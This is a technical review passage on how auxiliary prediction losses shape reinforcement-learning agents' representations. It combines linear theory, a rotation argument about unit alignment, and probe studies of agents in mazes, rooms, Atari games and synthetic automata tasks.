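If the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in cell 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the values of the four cells are 3.893, 2.893, 1.607 and 1.607. These values are 2.5 times the constant pattern, plus 0.893 times the "which room" pattern, plus 0.5 times the "which cell of the first room" pattern.

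A two-dimensional representation that spans the top two eigenvectors encodes which room the agent is in but gives cells 1 and 2 the same features. A linear head's best estimates from these features are 3.393, 3.393, 1.607 and 1.607, so the agent underestimates the value of the rewarding cell and overestimates that of its neighbour.

The first two rows of $P$ are identical, so cells 1 and 2 have the same next-state probabilities. Separating them does not reduce a loss that only scores next-state predictions, even in a larger representation, whereas predicting the current cell's reward would separate them. An auxiliary loss that ignores reward can therefore give the agent features for many tasks while omitting one that its own task requires. Conversely, a single feature equal to $V$ would represent the value function exactly for this reward but could be useless for another.

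### How value predictions pick up the structure of the environment

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, studied how these features change in the course of training. They began with temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves each value estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state, the error at time $t$ is

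$$V_t - V = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}(V_0 - V)$$

The error along each eigenvector shrinks at the rate $1 - \gamma\lambda$. In the two rooms, the rates are 0.1 for the constant pattern, 0.28 for "which room" and 1 for the two cell patterns. At $t = 5$, 61% of the error remains along the constant pattern and 25% along the room pattern, but less than 1% along the cell patterns. The remaining error consists almost entirely of the persistent patterns, even if the environment has no rewards. Monte Carlo learning, which fits complete returns, shrinks every part of the error at the same rate, so the error does not become concentrated in the persistent patterns.

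Lyle and Rowland then analysed features that many heads share. In one version, every head predicts the same value function with different random weights. If there is no reward, the span of $\Phi$ approaches that of the top $k$ eigenvectors. In the two rooms with $k = 2$, one of these eigenvectors is constant and the other distinguishes the rooms. But the features also shrink towards zero, so an agent that rarely finds a reward risks losing its representation.

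In another version, each head predicts the value of its own random pseudo-reward. The features then converge to $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}Z$ instead of vanishing, where $Z$ is a matrix of random numbers. In the two rooms, $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$ multiplies the constant pattern by 10 and the room pattern by 3.57, and leaves each cell pattern unchanged. Cells 1 and 2 then have slightly different features, but every feature is a random mixture of all four patterns, so none represents the room alone.

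These results rest on several assumptions:

- The policy is fixed, and training uses exact averages in which every state counts equally.
- The number of heads is infinite, and their random weights stay frozen while the features learn.
- For convergence to the eigenvectors, $P$ has real eigenvectors, and no two eigenvalues have the same size.

The two-room example violates the last condition because the eigenvalue 0 occurs twice. This doesn't matter with two features, because only the gap between 0.8 and 0 is relevant. Freezing the heads is a more serious restriction. Lyle and Rowland let the heads learn in a small grid with four rooms, and a feature first came to resemble a smooth, persistent eigenvector. It later converged to the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, which is not smooth at all.

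The same analysis implies that when an agent uses infinitely many heads to predict returns under several policies or discount factors, its features develop as if it had a single task with the average policy or discount factor. The variety of tasks therefore adds nothing. To avoid this, Lyle and Rowland suggest initializing the heads for each task in separate subspaces.

Lyle and Rowland also tested whether random pseudo-rewards would help most where rewards are rare, as they expected. A Q-learning agent with these added tasks did well in Montezuma's Revenge and in a version of Pong that hid the negative rewards. The tasks also helped in games with frequent rewards, which they had not expected, although training was unstable in Seaquest. These results fit the theory, but we cannot confirm from scores alone that the network's features resembled the predicted ones.

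### Proto-value networks

Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Proto-Value Networks*, used this kind of theory to design an auxiliary task. If $\Psi$ is a table with one row per state and one column per auxiliary target, training with linear heads amounts to minimising

$$\lVert \Phi W - \Psi \rVert^2$$

over both the features and the head weights $W$. At the minimum, the features lie in the span of the top left singular vectors of $\Psi$, which are the patterns over states that best summarise the whole table.

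A natural choice for $\Psi$ is the successor representation, the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state. Starting from cell 1 in the two-room example, the entries are 3.893 for cell 1, 2.893 for cell 2, and 1.607 for each cell of the other room. These match the values above because, with a reward of 1 per visit, the value equals the expected discounted number of visits. The best two-feature summary again keeps the constant and the room, and drops the distinction between cells within a room.

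An agent playing a video game rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so Farebrother and colleagues replaced single states with sets of states defined by randomly initialised networks. Each head predicts how much discounted time an agent acting at random would spend in one of these sets. The team trained the representation on stored data from Atari games, then learned values with only a linear layer on top. On a number of games, the resulting agent matched DQN, a standard Q-learning agent, after about 4 million interactions with the game's reward, a fraction of what DQN needs.

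The idealised theory doesn't explain how the number of tasks affected the representations. The smallest networks produced their best representations with 10 or fewer tasks, and the largest with 50 to 100. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that a single task may shape a network of limited size much more richly than the theory implies.

### Self-prediction against observation prediction

Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, applied the linear model to the two families of next-state losses. Averaged over states, they are

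$$\mathcal{L}_{obs} = \lVert \Phi F D - P \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{self} = \lVert \Phi F - P\Phi \rVert^2$$

where $F$ predicts the next features from the present ones, $D$ decodes them into an observation, and a stop-gradient holds the target $P\Phi$ constant. They also add the TD loss to each, to see what happens when the auxiliary loss has to share the representation.

Their analysis assumes a fixed policy, uniform sampling of states, an $F$ that learns much faster than the features, and a starting point that rules out collapse. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) examined collapse as a flaw in self-prediction.

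Under these conditions, self-prediction alone tends towards the top eigenvectors of $P$ (if the eigenvalues are real and positive), while observation prediction alone converges to the top singular vectors. The two coincide if $P$ is symmetric, so that every move is as likely as its reverse, but differ if the environment has a one-way door. The singular vectors are the better choice for an unknown reward, so Voelcker and colleagues expect observation prediction to learn better features when the reinforcement learning loss doesn't train the representation.

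They model a distraction as a second process that runs independently of the first and never affects the reward. The eigenvalues of the combined system are the products of the two processes' eigenvalues. Suppose the two rooms also contain a lamp that keeps its state with probability 0.95 and otherwise switches, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.9. The leading eigenvalues of the combined system are then 1, 0.9 for the lamp, 0.8 for the room and 0.72 for both together. A two-dimensional representation trained on either loss alone would track the lamp but not the room. If the lamp instead took a random state at every step, its second eigenvalue would be 0 and the representation would track the room, so a predictable distraction is more harmful than pure noise.

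Adding the TD loss can make the representation keep the room feature. If both cells of the first room give a reward, the value function depends only on the constant feature and the room feature. Self-prediction has zero error on these two features, because the agent can predict each from its own present value, so the self-prediction loss does not conflict with the TD loss. More generally, Voelcker and colleagues prove that if the reward is a combination of at most $k$ eigenvectors, the combined loss has a stationary point with no value error, but they do not prove that training reaches it. The original reward in cell 1 is a combination of three eigenvectors, so the result applies with three features but not with two.

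For observation prediction, they claim the opposite, that a combined solution never minimises the value error if the reward's eigenvectors fall outside the span of the top $k$ singular vectors. This seems too strong, because in the lamp example, where $P$ is symmetric, the gradient of the observation loss also vanishes when the features are the constant and the room. The theoretical advantage of self-prediction as an auxiliary loss therefore appears to depend on $P$ being asymmetric.

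Voelcker and colleagues then trained deep Q-learning agents on five simplified Atari games with 30 seeds each. Self-prediction worked better than observation prediction as an auxiliary loss in three of the five games. When the prediction loss alone trained the features, observation prediction was clearly better, and self-prediction learned nothing useful in several games. Both results are consistent with the theory.

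Experiments supported other predictions less well. In the linear model, scrambling the observations with an invertible matrix does not change which information self-prediction keeps, but scrambling the game images with a random matrix badly hurt every agent. Adding two copies of another game to the image as predictable distractions prevented learning in several cases and gave neither loss a clear advantage.

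In the model, $P$ also averages over the agent's actions, whereas SPR and MR.Q predict the outcome of a particular action. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal et al., 2024) relates both kinds of self-prediction to compressed descriptions of the environment's dynamics. In its experiments, the two performed very similarly on many tasks, and on the others the better one varied by task.

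### When the two losses pull in different directions

In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), a self-prediction loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. One possible cause of the harm is gradient conflict. Each loss's gradient gives the direction to move the shared weights to reduce that loss, and if these directions are opposed, reducing one loss increases the other.

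*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a single weight $\theta$, a main loss of $(\theta-10)^2$ and an auxiliary loss of $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$ the gradients are −60 and −40, so following either one increases the weight, and the auxiliary loss speeds up learning. At $\theta = 5$ the gradients are −10 and 10, which cancel. An agent that adds the losses therefore stops there with a main loss of 25, although the minimum is 0.

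Du and colleagues measure agreement by the cosine similarity of the gradients $g_{main}$ and $g_{aux}$ in the shared weights, which is negative if the two point more than 90 degrees apart. Their update, with step size $\alpha$, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\big(g_{main} + \max(0, \cos(g_{main}, g_{aux}))\, g_{aux}\big)$$

In the example, the auxiliary loss helps until $\theta$ reaches 0. The cosine then turns negative, so the update no longer includes the auxiliary gradient, and $\theta$ continues to 10. A simpler version adds the whole auxiliary gradient if the cosine is not negative and none otherwise. Du and colleagues used this version in most of their experiments because small batches give a noisy estimate of the cosine, and its sign is easier to estimate than its value.

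They prove that with small enough steps the update converges to a local minimum of the main loss, whatever the auxiliary gradient is. The auxiliary loss can still slow learning, as it did in one of their toy problems. The rule also discards some helpful gradients, since an auxiliary loss with a negative cosine at one moment may still help over the whole of training. In an image classification test with an unrelated auxiliary task, the method reached the same accuracy as training without that task, but it began to block the harmful gradients only after about 15,000 steps.

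The proof also requires the main update to be the gradient of some fixed loss. Du and colleagues point out that Q-learning updates are not the gradient of any function, and an agent's data change as its policy improves. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover many agents that use auxiliary tasks.

There is little direct evidence that gradient conflict explains failures in such agents. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020), in *Work in Progress*, trained A2C agents in Doom to predict discounted sums of future images. Scores fell when the auxiliary loss weight was too high or too low, and the best weight differed between scenarios. They speculate that at high weights the auxiliary gradients interfere with the policy's gradients, but they did not measure the angle between them.

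Dropping an auxiliary loss whenever it opposes the main loss could also make a representation less informative to a person. If the policy has no use for depth, for example, this rule may leave depth harder to decode than a fixed weight on the depth loss would.

### Which features latent prediction keeps

The linear results describe patterns over states, but a person would rather know whether the representation contains a particular feature, such as the colour of a traffic light. Researchers have recently studied this question in joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), which train an encoder by self-prediction, usually without reward, and add a penalty to prevent collapse. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg write in *Predictive Closure* (2026) that earlier work judged each feature by how slowly it changes or how predictable it is. For example, Karmann and colleagues (2026) found that a JEPA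 model of Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball.

Levy and colleagues argue that training selects features as a set. Let $Y_t(S)$ be the values at time $t$ of the features in a set $S$. Among the sets that exactly fill the representation's capacity, an ideally trained encoder keeps the one that maximises

$$I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

the mutual information between the set's present and next values, which measures how much knowing the present reduces uncertainty about what comes next.

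Suppose a traffic light takes a random colour at each step, and a cyclist rides at the next step if the light is green now. The light's present colour carries no information about its next colour, and the cyclist's present movement carries none about the next movement, which depends on a new random colour. Each feature alone therefore scores 0 bits. Together they score 1 bit, because the light's present colour determines whether the cyclist rides next. There is therefore a reason for an encoder with room for both features to keep them, even though each scores nothing individually.

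A test of this used artificial sequences of image collages and a representation of only three numbers. A randomly coloured light became easier to decode from those numbers as it became more useful for predicting which image would change next, even though the light's own next colour remained unpredictable.

In another test, the collage had two pairs of images, A with B and C with D, and C often moved into D's position in the next frame. An auxiliary loss for reconstructing C could make D easier to decode too, and A and B harder to decode. When that loss had its highest weight, a probe decoded D almost as accurately as C, although no loss targeted D. The experiment used one training run per setting and a deliberately tiny representation, so the effect may be much weaker in a large agent. But it suggests that an auxiliary loss on one nameable quantity can make others easier or harder to decode.

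Nothing in this objective specifically preserves information that matters for reward. Levy and colleagues discuss a 2026 experiment by Pendharkar in which a random visual cue determined which action would earn a reward. The cue predicted nothing else in the scene, and a probe could barely decode it from a JEPA representation trained without reward. This is the same problem as the lost cell in the two-room example.

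### The rotation argument

All these theories describe what information the representation contains. Levy and colleagues explicitly leave aside how the representation encodes its features together, and the results of Lyle and Rowland and of Farebrother and colleagues concern the span of the features, which many different sets of features share. There is a simple argument that an ordinary auxiliary loss cannot determine the arrangement:

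1. The head computes its predictions from the feature vector as $W\phi(s)$.
2. The loss depends on $W$ and $\phi$ only through those predictions.
3. Training can give $W$ any values.
4. The layers below can produce $A\phi(s)$ as easily as $\phi(s)$, for any invertible matrix $A$, and the policy and value outputs can adjust in the same way as the head.

For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $\phi$ with $A\phi$ and $W$ with $WA^{-1}$ leaves every prediction and the loss unchanged, because $(WA^{-1})(A\phi) = W\phi$. Linear decodability doesn't change either, because a probe's weights can also be multiplied by $A^{-1}$. But $A$ can mix the units, so the loss can make features decodable without aligning them with individual units.

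Here are three representations of the room in the two-room example:

| Version | Units in the first room | Units in the second room |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per room | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Constant and difference | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Mixture | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

To predict a target of 1 in the first room and −1 in the second, the head needs the weights (1, −1) for the first version, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, −0.5) for the third. All three versions predict the target perfectly, but the units of the mixture are much harder to label.

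The argument also covers prediction heads with hidden layers, as long as the first layer takes freely weighted sums of the features, because that layer can absorb $A^{-1}$. The argument is narrower for self-prediction because the target is the features themselves, and stretching them would change a squared error. Rotating the features changes neither squared error nor cosine similarity, and a rotation is enough to mix the units.

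Real networks violate the fourth premise. Many use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. A ReLU layer cannot output the −1 in the second version, but it can output the mixture, whose numbers are all positive. ReLU therefore rules out many arrangements, but not all of the unreadable ones.

Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, penalises stretching the features but not rotating them in a linear network, because rotating a set of weights does not change the sum of their squares. With ReLU, it can also favour one unit per room over the mixture. If the mixture is scaled down until its activations have the same sum of squares as those of the version with one unit per room, its head needs squared weights totalling 5 instead of 2.

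A penalty on the sum of absolute activations, which encourages sparsity, also favours the first version because, at equal scale, its total activation is 1 in each room, compared with 1.26 for the mixture. Rotating the first version by 45 degrees would raise the total to 1.41. The penalty can therefore select particular axes, but it favours rarely active units, which need not represent a quantity with a name. For example, a unit that fires in cell 1 or cell 3 is no more active than one that fires throughout the first room.

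Auxiliary losses may still lead to aligned features, but by this argument any alignment must come from something besides the prediction target, such as the activation function, weight decay or an explicit sparsity penalty. How much these contribute in trained agents has to be measured. A designer can also violate the third premise by fixing the head so that the first unit must equal the first target. That unit would then have a clear meaning, although the policy might still not use it.

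## Evidence from probes: can more be read from the agent's activations?

The theory suggests that an auxiliary loss can make a quantity easier to decode without giving it its own unit. Several groups have measured how well information can be decoded from networks trained with prediction losses. Some losses made far more information decodable, others made no difference, and in one maze, position was harder to decode from the agent that predicted depth than from a plain agent. Few of these comparisons separate the effect of the loss from other differences between the agents.

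### Decoding an agent's position in a maze

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski and colleagues probed the agent's activations for its position. They divided each maze into cells (50 in the small mazes, 135 in the large ones and 77 in the I-maze) and trained a linear classifier to predict which cell the agent was in. The classifier's input was the output of the top LSTM or, in an agent without an LSTM, the output of the last layer of the image network. A stop-gradient prevented the classifier's training from changing the agent.

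The depth head was not trained to output a position, and many corridors in a maze have the same depth map. The probe therefore tests for more than the depth that the loss trained the agent to predict. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Maze | No LSTM | One LSTM, no auxiliary task | Depth from top LSTM (D2) | Both depth heads and loop closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-maze | 42.2 | 87.8 | 62.3 | 61.0 |
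| Static 1 (small) | 64.3 | 88.6 | 95.4 | 94.5 |
| Static 2 (large) | 55.6 | 80.4 | 94.0 | 92.6 |
| Random Goal 1 (small) | 51.8 | 51.1 | 85.5 | 83.7 |
| Random Goal 2 (large) | 30.0 | 33.4 | 72.4 | 81.5 |

A uniform guess would be right 2% of the time in a small maze and 0.7% in a large one, so all these agents carry a good deal of information about position. Even the agent with no memory reaches 64.3% in the small static maze, because a single view often identifies the place. In Random Goal 1, the agent with one LSTM does no better than the agent without one, which suggests that its memory holds little extra information about position that a linear classifier could use.

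With the D2 agent, decoding accuracy rises from 51.1% to 85.5% in one random-goal maze and from 33.4% to 72.4% in the other. The decoder's uncertainty jumps when the agent restarts in a new place and falls as the agent sees more of the maze, as one would expect if the agent were working out its location.

In the I-maze the result reverses, and accuracy drops from 87.8% to 62.3%. The maze's symmetry may explain this. Mirowski and colleagues give that explanation for a related agent with 68.5% accuracy, which predicted depth from the convolutional layers and also predicted loop closures. Opposite branches of the I-maze look nearly identical, and the route to one arm requires the same actions as the route to the diagonally opposite arm, for example going straight and then turning left twice. An agent can therefore use the same policy for both arms without tracking which one it is in.

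They supported this with a plot that compresses the LSTM's activations to two dimensions. The plain agent's activations formed four clusters, one for each goal location. With auxiliary losses, the agent's activations formed two main clusters, each combining diagonally opposite arms. The explanation probably applies to the D2 agent too, although they did not plot its activations. The D2 agent that they probed scored 269 points in the I-maze, against 203 for the plain agent, even though its position was harder to decode.

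The figure may also be low because the decoder read only the upper of the agent's two LSTMs, so it would have missed any information about position held in the lower one. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the lower LSTM passes the currently relevant goal to the upper one.

### Other explanations for the maze results

The agents in the table with auxiliary losses also had a second LSTM and extra inputs, including their own velocity. Velocity is an especially serious confound because an agent can estimate its position by adding up its movements, without any auxiliary task. The right comparison would have been an agent with the second LSTM and extra inputs but no auxiliary loss. Mirowski and colleagues trained such an agent but did not report its position accuracy.

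Each figure also comes from a single agent, the one with the highest reward, evaluated over 100 episodes. The table therefore does not show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

The agents had not learned the task equally well either. Doubling the plain agent's training frames in Random Goal 2 raised its accuracy from 33.4% to 64.1% according to the paper's table, or 66.5% according to its text. This is still below the 72.4% that the D2 agent reached with half the frames. The longer training also makes up for the extra updates that a depth loss provides.

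But the longer run also shows that a plain agent's position becomes much easier to decode as the agent improves. With equal training, the difference between the two agents fell from 39 points to about 16. The next table ranks the Random Goal 2 results by score. Each score is an average over the best five agents, while the accuracy again comes from one agent.

| Agent | Frames (millions) | Score | Position accuracy (%) |
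|---|---|---|---|
| One LSTM, no auxiliary task | 120 | 57 | 33.4 |
| Depth from convolutional layers, and loop closure | 120 | 90 | 51.0 |
| One LSTM, no auxiliary task | 240 | 90 | 64.1 |
| Both depth heads and loop closure | 120 | 91 | 81.5 |
| Depth from top LSTM (D2) | 120 | 103 | 72.4 |
| Depth from top LSTM (D2) | 240 | 114 | 80.6 |

Three agents scored about 90 points, with decoding accuracies of 51.0%, 64.1% and 81.5%. The agent at 51.0% had auxiliary losses, and the one at 64.1% was the plain agent. The highest accuracies all come from agents that predicted depth from the top LSTM, the layer that the decoder read. A depth loss on that layer probably makes position easier to decode in these mazes, but the size of the effect is unknown because there is only one agent per row and there are several confounds.

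### Asking a frozen agent about the objects it has seen

*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) reports a cleaner comparison. The agents explored an L-shaped room containing objects of 50 kinds in 10 colours, arranged differently in every episode. An agent earned 1 point for its first visit to each object, and the points became available again once it had visited them all. This task encourages the agent to look at every object but does not require it to remember what the objects looked like.

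Das and colleagues trained three agents with the same image network and two-layer LSTM. The first had no auxiliary loss. The second learned to tell its true future observations from decoys, using a contrastive loss called CPC|A that resembles the one Ye and colleagues used in realistic houses. The third used SimCore, the generative approach that beat pixel control on DMLab-30, to predict images up to 16 steps ahead from the actions the agent took. The second and third agents learned their prediction tasks together with the policy, so their prediction losses are auxiliary losses.

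At the end of an episode, a decoder received the LSTM's activations and an English question, such as "What shape is the red object?", and produced a one-word answer. The agent's last view might not show the object, so the answer often had to come from memory. A stop-gradient prevented the questions from influencing the agent.

Das and colleagues added two agents for comparison. One received blank images, which shows how often a decoder can guess correctly from the question alone. The other trained without the stop-gradient, so its representation could adapt to the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three seeds, with margins of 1 to 6 percentage points.

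| Question | Blank images | No auxiliary loss | CPC\|A | SimCore | Trained to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the object with a given colour | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| Colour of a given object | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Whether a given object is present | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| Number of objects of a given shape | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| Number of objects of a given colour | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
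| Colour of an object near another object | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| Shape of an object near another object | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| All questions, including comparisons | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

A decoder could read the colours and shapes of objects from SimCore's activations, but not from those of the other two agents. SimCore's advantage varies by question. On shapes, it scores 72%, compared with 4% for the blank-image agent. On whether an object is present, its 72% is a modest gain, because a decoder can answer this yes-or-no question correctly 63% of the time without seeing anything.

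The results count against the explanation that SimCore's agent only did better because it explored more effectively and saw more objects. Every agent with working vision visited all the objects more than once. CPC|A and SimCore both collected more reward than the plain agent, which suggests that both improved exploration, but CPC|A did not make the answers any easier to decode. In this experiment, an auxiliary loss could improve performance without making the representation more readable.

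CPC|A did teach its agent something about the room. When Das and colleagues trained a different decoder to reconstruct a map of the room from above, it made smaller errors with the CPC|A agent than with the plain agent. One quantity can be easier to decode from a representation even when another is not, so a claim about decodability has to name the quantity.

The decoder was an LSTM rather than a linear probe, and it ran for 12 steps before answering. SimCore's accuracy improved as the number of steps rose from 1 to 12, then declined, so some of the information was evidently hard to extract. That information must still have come from the agent's activations, because the decoder's only other input was the question and the objects changed in every episode. With the plain agent, accuracy on the shape question stayed at chance at every decoder size, so a weak decoder does not explain that agent's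 poor result.

Das and colleagues also withheld some combinations of colour and shape from the decoder's training. The decoder might be trained on blue cars and green tables, for example, and then tested on a blue table. With SimCore, the decoder answered well above chance, though less accurately than on familiar combinations. The researchers take this as circumstantial evidence that the agent stores colour and shape somewhat separately. The result does not show that particular units represent blue or tables.

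The ranking was the same in a rectangular DeepMind Lab room with six objects, where the questions covered only colours and all the settings were unchanged. This is decent evidence that adding a prediction loss while training a policy can make nameable facts readable from the agent's activations. It also suggests that the choice of prediction loss matters a great deal, because the contrastive one failed in both rooms.

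### State variables in Atari games

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a broader test of what representations trained with prediction losses encode. An Atari console keeps the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. Anand and colleagues used annotated source code to work out which bytes held variables such as the score, the remaining lives, and the positions of the player, enemies and missiles. This gave them 308 labelled variables across 22 games.

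The encoders learned from images collected either by an agent that moved at random or by one that had already been trained to play. They were not trained on reward, and no policy used them. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a prediction loss alone on an image network, and the result could change when a reinforcement learning loss also trains the network.

For each variable, they trained a linear probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1. The table covers the first six games in alphabetical order, using frames from the random agent.

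| Game | Most common value | Untrained network | Pixel prediction | ST-DIM | Trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Berzerk | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Bowling | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Boxing | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Breakout | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Demon Attack | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

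ST-DIM, the paper's own contrastive method, learns to match a frame, and small patches of it, with the next frame and to reject frames from other moments. Because it uses patches as well as whole images, its training favors encoding small moving objects. In five of these six games, the variables were easier to read from its representation than from one trained to predict the next frame's pixels.

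The other columns need to be compared with the one for the untrained network. In Breakout, a network with random weights already allows an F1 score of 0.51, because random filters preserve much of the image. Pixel prediction raises this to 0.70, so training accounts for only 0.19 of its 0.53 gain over always guessing the most common value. In Asteroids, pixel prediction does not improve on the untrained network.

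Training can even remove information that a random network keeps. In Freeway, the untrained network scores 0.50, while a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct each image, scores 0.01, the same as always guessing the most common value. This fits Jaderberg and colleagues' suspicion about reconstruction, although the encoder here was trained without reward.

A contrastive loss succeeded here but failed in Das and colleagues' rooms. These results don't necessarily conflict, because an Atari frame shows nearly all the variables at once, whereas answering the questions about the room required an agent to remember objects no longer in view.

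### Hidden automata

There is no agreed list of what an agent needs to know in a game or a room. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses tasks for which the relevant state is known exactly. It is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and its tasks are small and artificial, but they allow controls that would be difficult in a maze.

In the mod 5 task, each episode produces a sequence of binary digits. At each step the agent picks the digit with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the complete binary number is divisible by 5. It sees every digit but is never shown the remainder when the number so far is divided by 5, which it has to track to play well. Appending a digit doubles the number and adds 0 or 1, so for the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 the remainders are 1, 2, 0 and 1.

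Allchin trained a recurrent network with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, and fitted a linear probe to predict the remainder. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common remainder. If the most common remainder occurs 40% of the time and the probe is right 70% of the time, the gap is 0.30.

In the main auxiliary task, a prediction head has to guess each symbol before it appears on an extra input channel. The channel shows one symbol per step, which identifies the new remainder with a probability set by the experimenter and is otherwise random. The reward below is a fraction of the best achievable reward, and the ranges are standard deviations over three seeds in the first two rows and five in the others.

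| Version of mod 5 | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| No extra channel | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.17 ± 0.16 |
| Channel always noise, with prediction loss | 0.50 ± 0.24 | 0.14 ± 0.16 |
| Channel informative 10% of the time, no prediction loss | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 0.38 ± 0.02 |
| Channel informative 10% of the time, with prediction loss | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.02 |

Predicting pure noise did not help, since the targets carried no information about the remainder. Zheng and colleagues' random targets, by contrast, still depended on what was on the screen.

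The probe gap is 0.33 larger in the fourth row than in the second. Judging by the third row, 0.24 of that difference comes from seeing the informative channel, and only 0.09 from the loss for predicting it. The loss made a bigger difference on sequences much longer than the 4 to 32 digits used in training. With 65 to 128 digits, it raised the reward from 0.61 ± 0.03 to 0.80 ± 0.14.

Allchin also tested a loss for predicting the digits themselves. On two easier tasks, it added nothing to what the agent learned without it, and it sometimes lowered the reward. The environment's digits are random, so predicting them does little to train the network to keep track of the remainder.

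A third loss trained the network to predict the true remainder, which is a privileged target. Its usefulness depended on how hard the task was. With remainders modulo 3, the loss raised the reward by only 0.03, and the ordinary agent had 99% of the probe gap of an agent trained on the true state. With remainders modulo 11, the loss raised the reward by 0.43, and the ordinary agent had only 31% of the gap. The reward gains in between were uneven, at 0.26, 0.36 and 0.25 for modulo 5, 7 and 9. Still, the pattern fits the idea that an auxiliary loss helps most where reward alone fails to teach the state.

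### Current and future body positions in OG-SPR

Liu and colleagues used probes to compare the two kinds of next-state prediction in OG-SPR, their agent that controls simulated robots from images. They froze the complete agent, a version without observation prediction and a version without self-prediction. They then trained linear probes to recover readings of the robot's body, such as its joint angles. One probe predicted the current readings from the latent state, and the other predicted the next readings from the combined representation of state and action.

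Agents that move differently also produce different test data, so Liu and colleagues trained each probe separately on data from all three versions' policies and averaged the errors. Lower errors mean that more can be read from the agent's activations.

| Task and version | Error, current body | Error, next body | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog trot: complete | 0.802 | 1.042 | 105 |
| Dog trot: no observation prediction | 0.803 | 1.053 | 79 |
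| Dog trot: no self-prediction | 0.984 | 0.908 | 62 |
| Humanoid walk: complete | 0.666 | 1.184 | 15 |
| Humanoid walk: no observation prediction | 0.666 | 1.193 | 12 |
| Humanoid walk: no self-prediction | 1.119 | 1.142 | 2 |
| Quadruped walk: complete | 0.565 | 1.185 | 837 |
| Quadruped walk: no observation prediction | 0.563 | 1.189 | 679 |
| Quadruped walk: no self-prediction | 1.848 | 1.088 | 795 |
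| Cheetah run: complete | 0.035 | 1.600 | 780 |
| Cheetah run: no observation prediction | 0.040 | 1.541 | 684 |
| Cheetah run: no self-prediction | 3.729 | 1.587 | 854 |

Self-prediction made the current body state easier to read on all four tasks. This is a little surprising, because its targets are the agent's own activations and no loss ties them to joint angles. Observation prediction had little effect on how easily the current body state could be read. On three tasks, the next body state could be read most accurately from the version with observation prediction but not self-prediction, but the differences were much smaller, and the 95% intervals overlap on all but dog trot.

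The cheetah results show that decodability can matter little for performance. The version without self-prediction scores higher than the complete agent, even though the probe's error for the current body is about 100 times as large. The cheetah can hardly run well without some information about its own body, so the information is most likely present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. OG-SPR's policy is a three-layer network, so it can use such a form. But self-prediction has to produce the next latent state through a final linear layer, which may encourage a simpler arrangement.

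Liu and colleagues did not probe an untrained encoder or an agent trained without auxiliary losses. Their results therefore compare one prediction loss with another, but do not show whether either makes the body more readable than reinforcement learning alone would.

### What a probe score leaves open

Even a linear probe can succeed by memorising. In Anand and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe had 256 inputs and 256 possible answers, so it had 65,536 weights to fit on 35,000 frames. Testing on new frames helps, but they may closely resemble the training frames. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for memorisation with control tasks, in which the researcher gives each type of input a random but fixed label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real quantity minus the accuracy on the random labels.

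For example, with a sequence of binary digits, one could assign a random label to each of the 16 combinations of the last four digits. Suppose one probe predicts the true remainder with 90% accuracy and the random labels with 80%, while another scores 85% and 30%. The second probe is less accurate, but its selectivity is much higher (55 points against 10), so it is better evidence that the network represents the remainder. Allchin includes a check of this kind, but Mirowski and colleagues' position decoder predates the method.

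Even high selectivity would not show that training produced the information. Allchin also tried the automata on Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained language model. On a short task with seven remainders, a linear probe had an accuracy of 0.87 before any reinforcement learning, while chance was 0.14. As with the Atari network, a fair test compares probe accuracy after reinforcement learning with accuracy on the same network before it.

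Some of these probes also test for the same quantity that the auxiliary loss trained the agent to predict, so a high score is unsurprising. The privileged loss in the automata experiments is an obvious case, and the informative channel is a milder one. The channel's symbol identifies the remainder whenever it is not noise, so the best way to predict the channel is to track the remainder.

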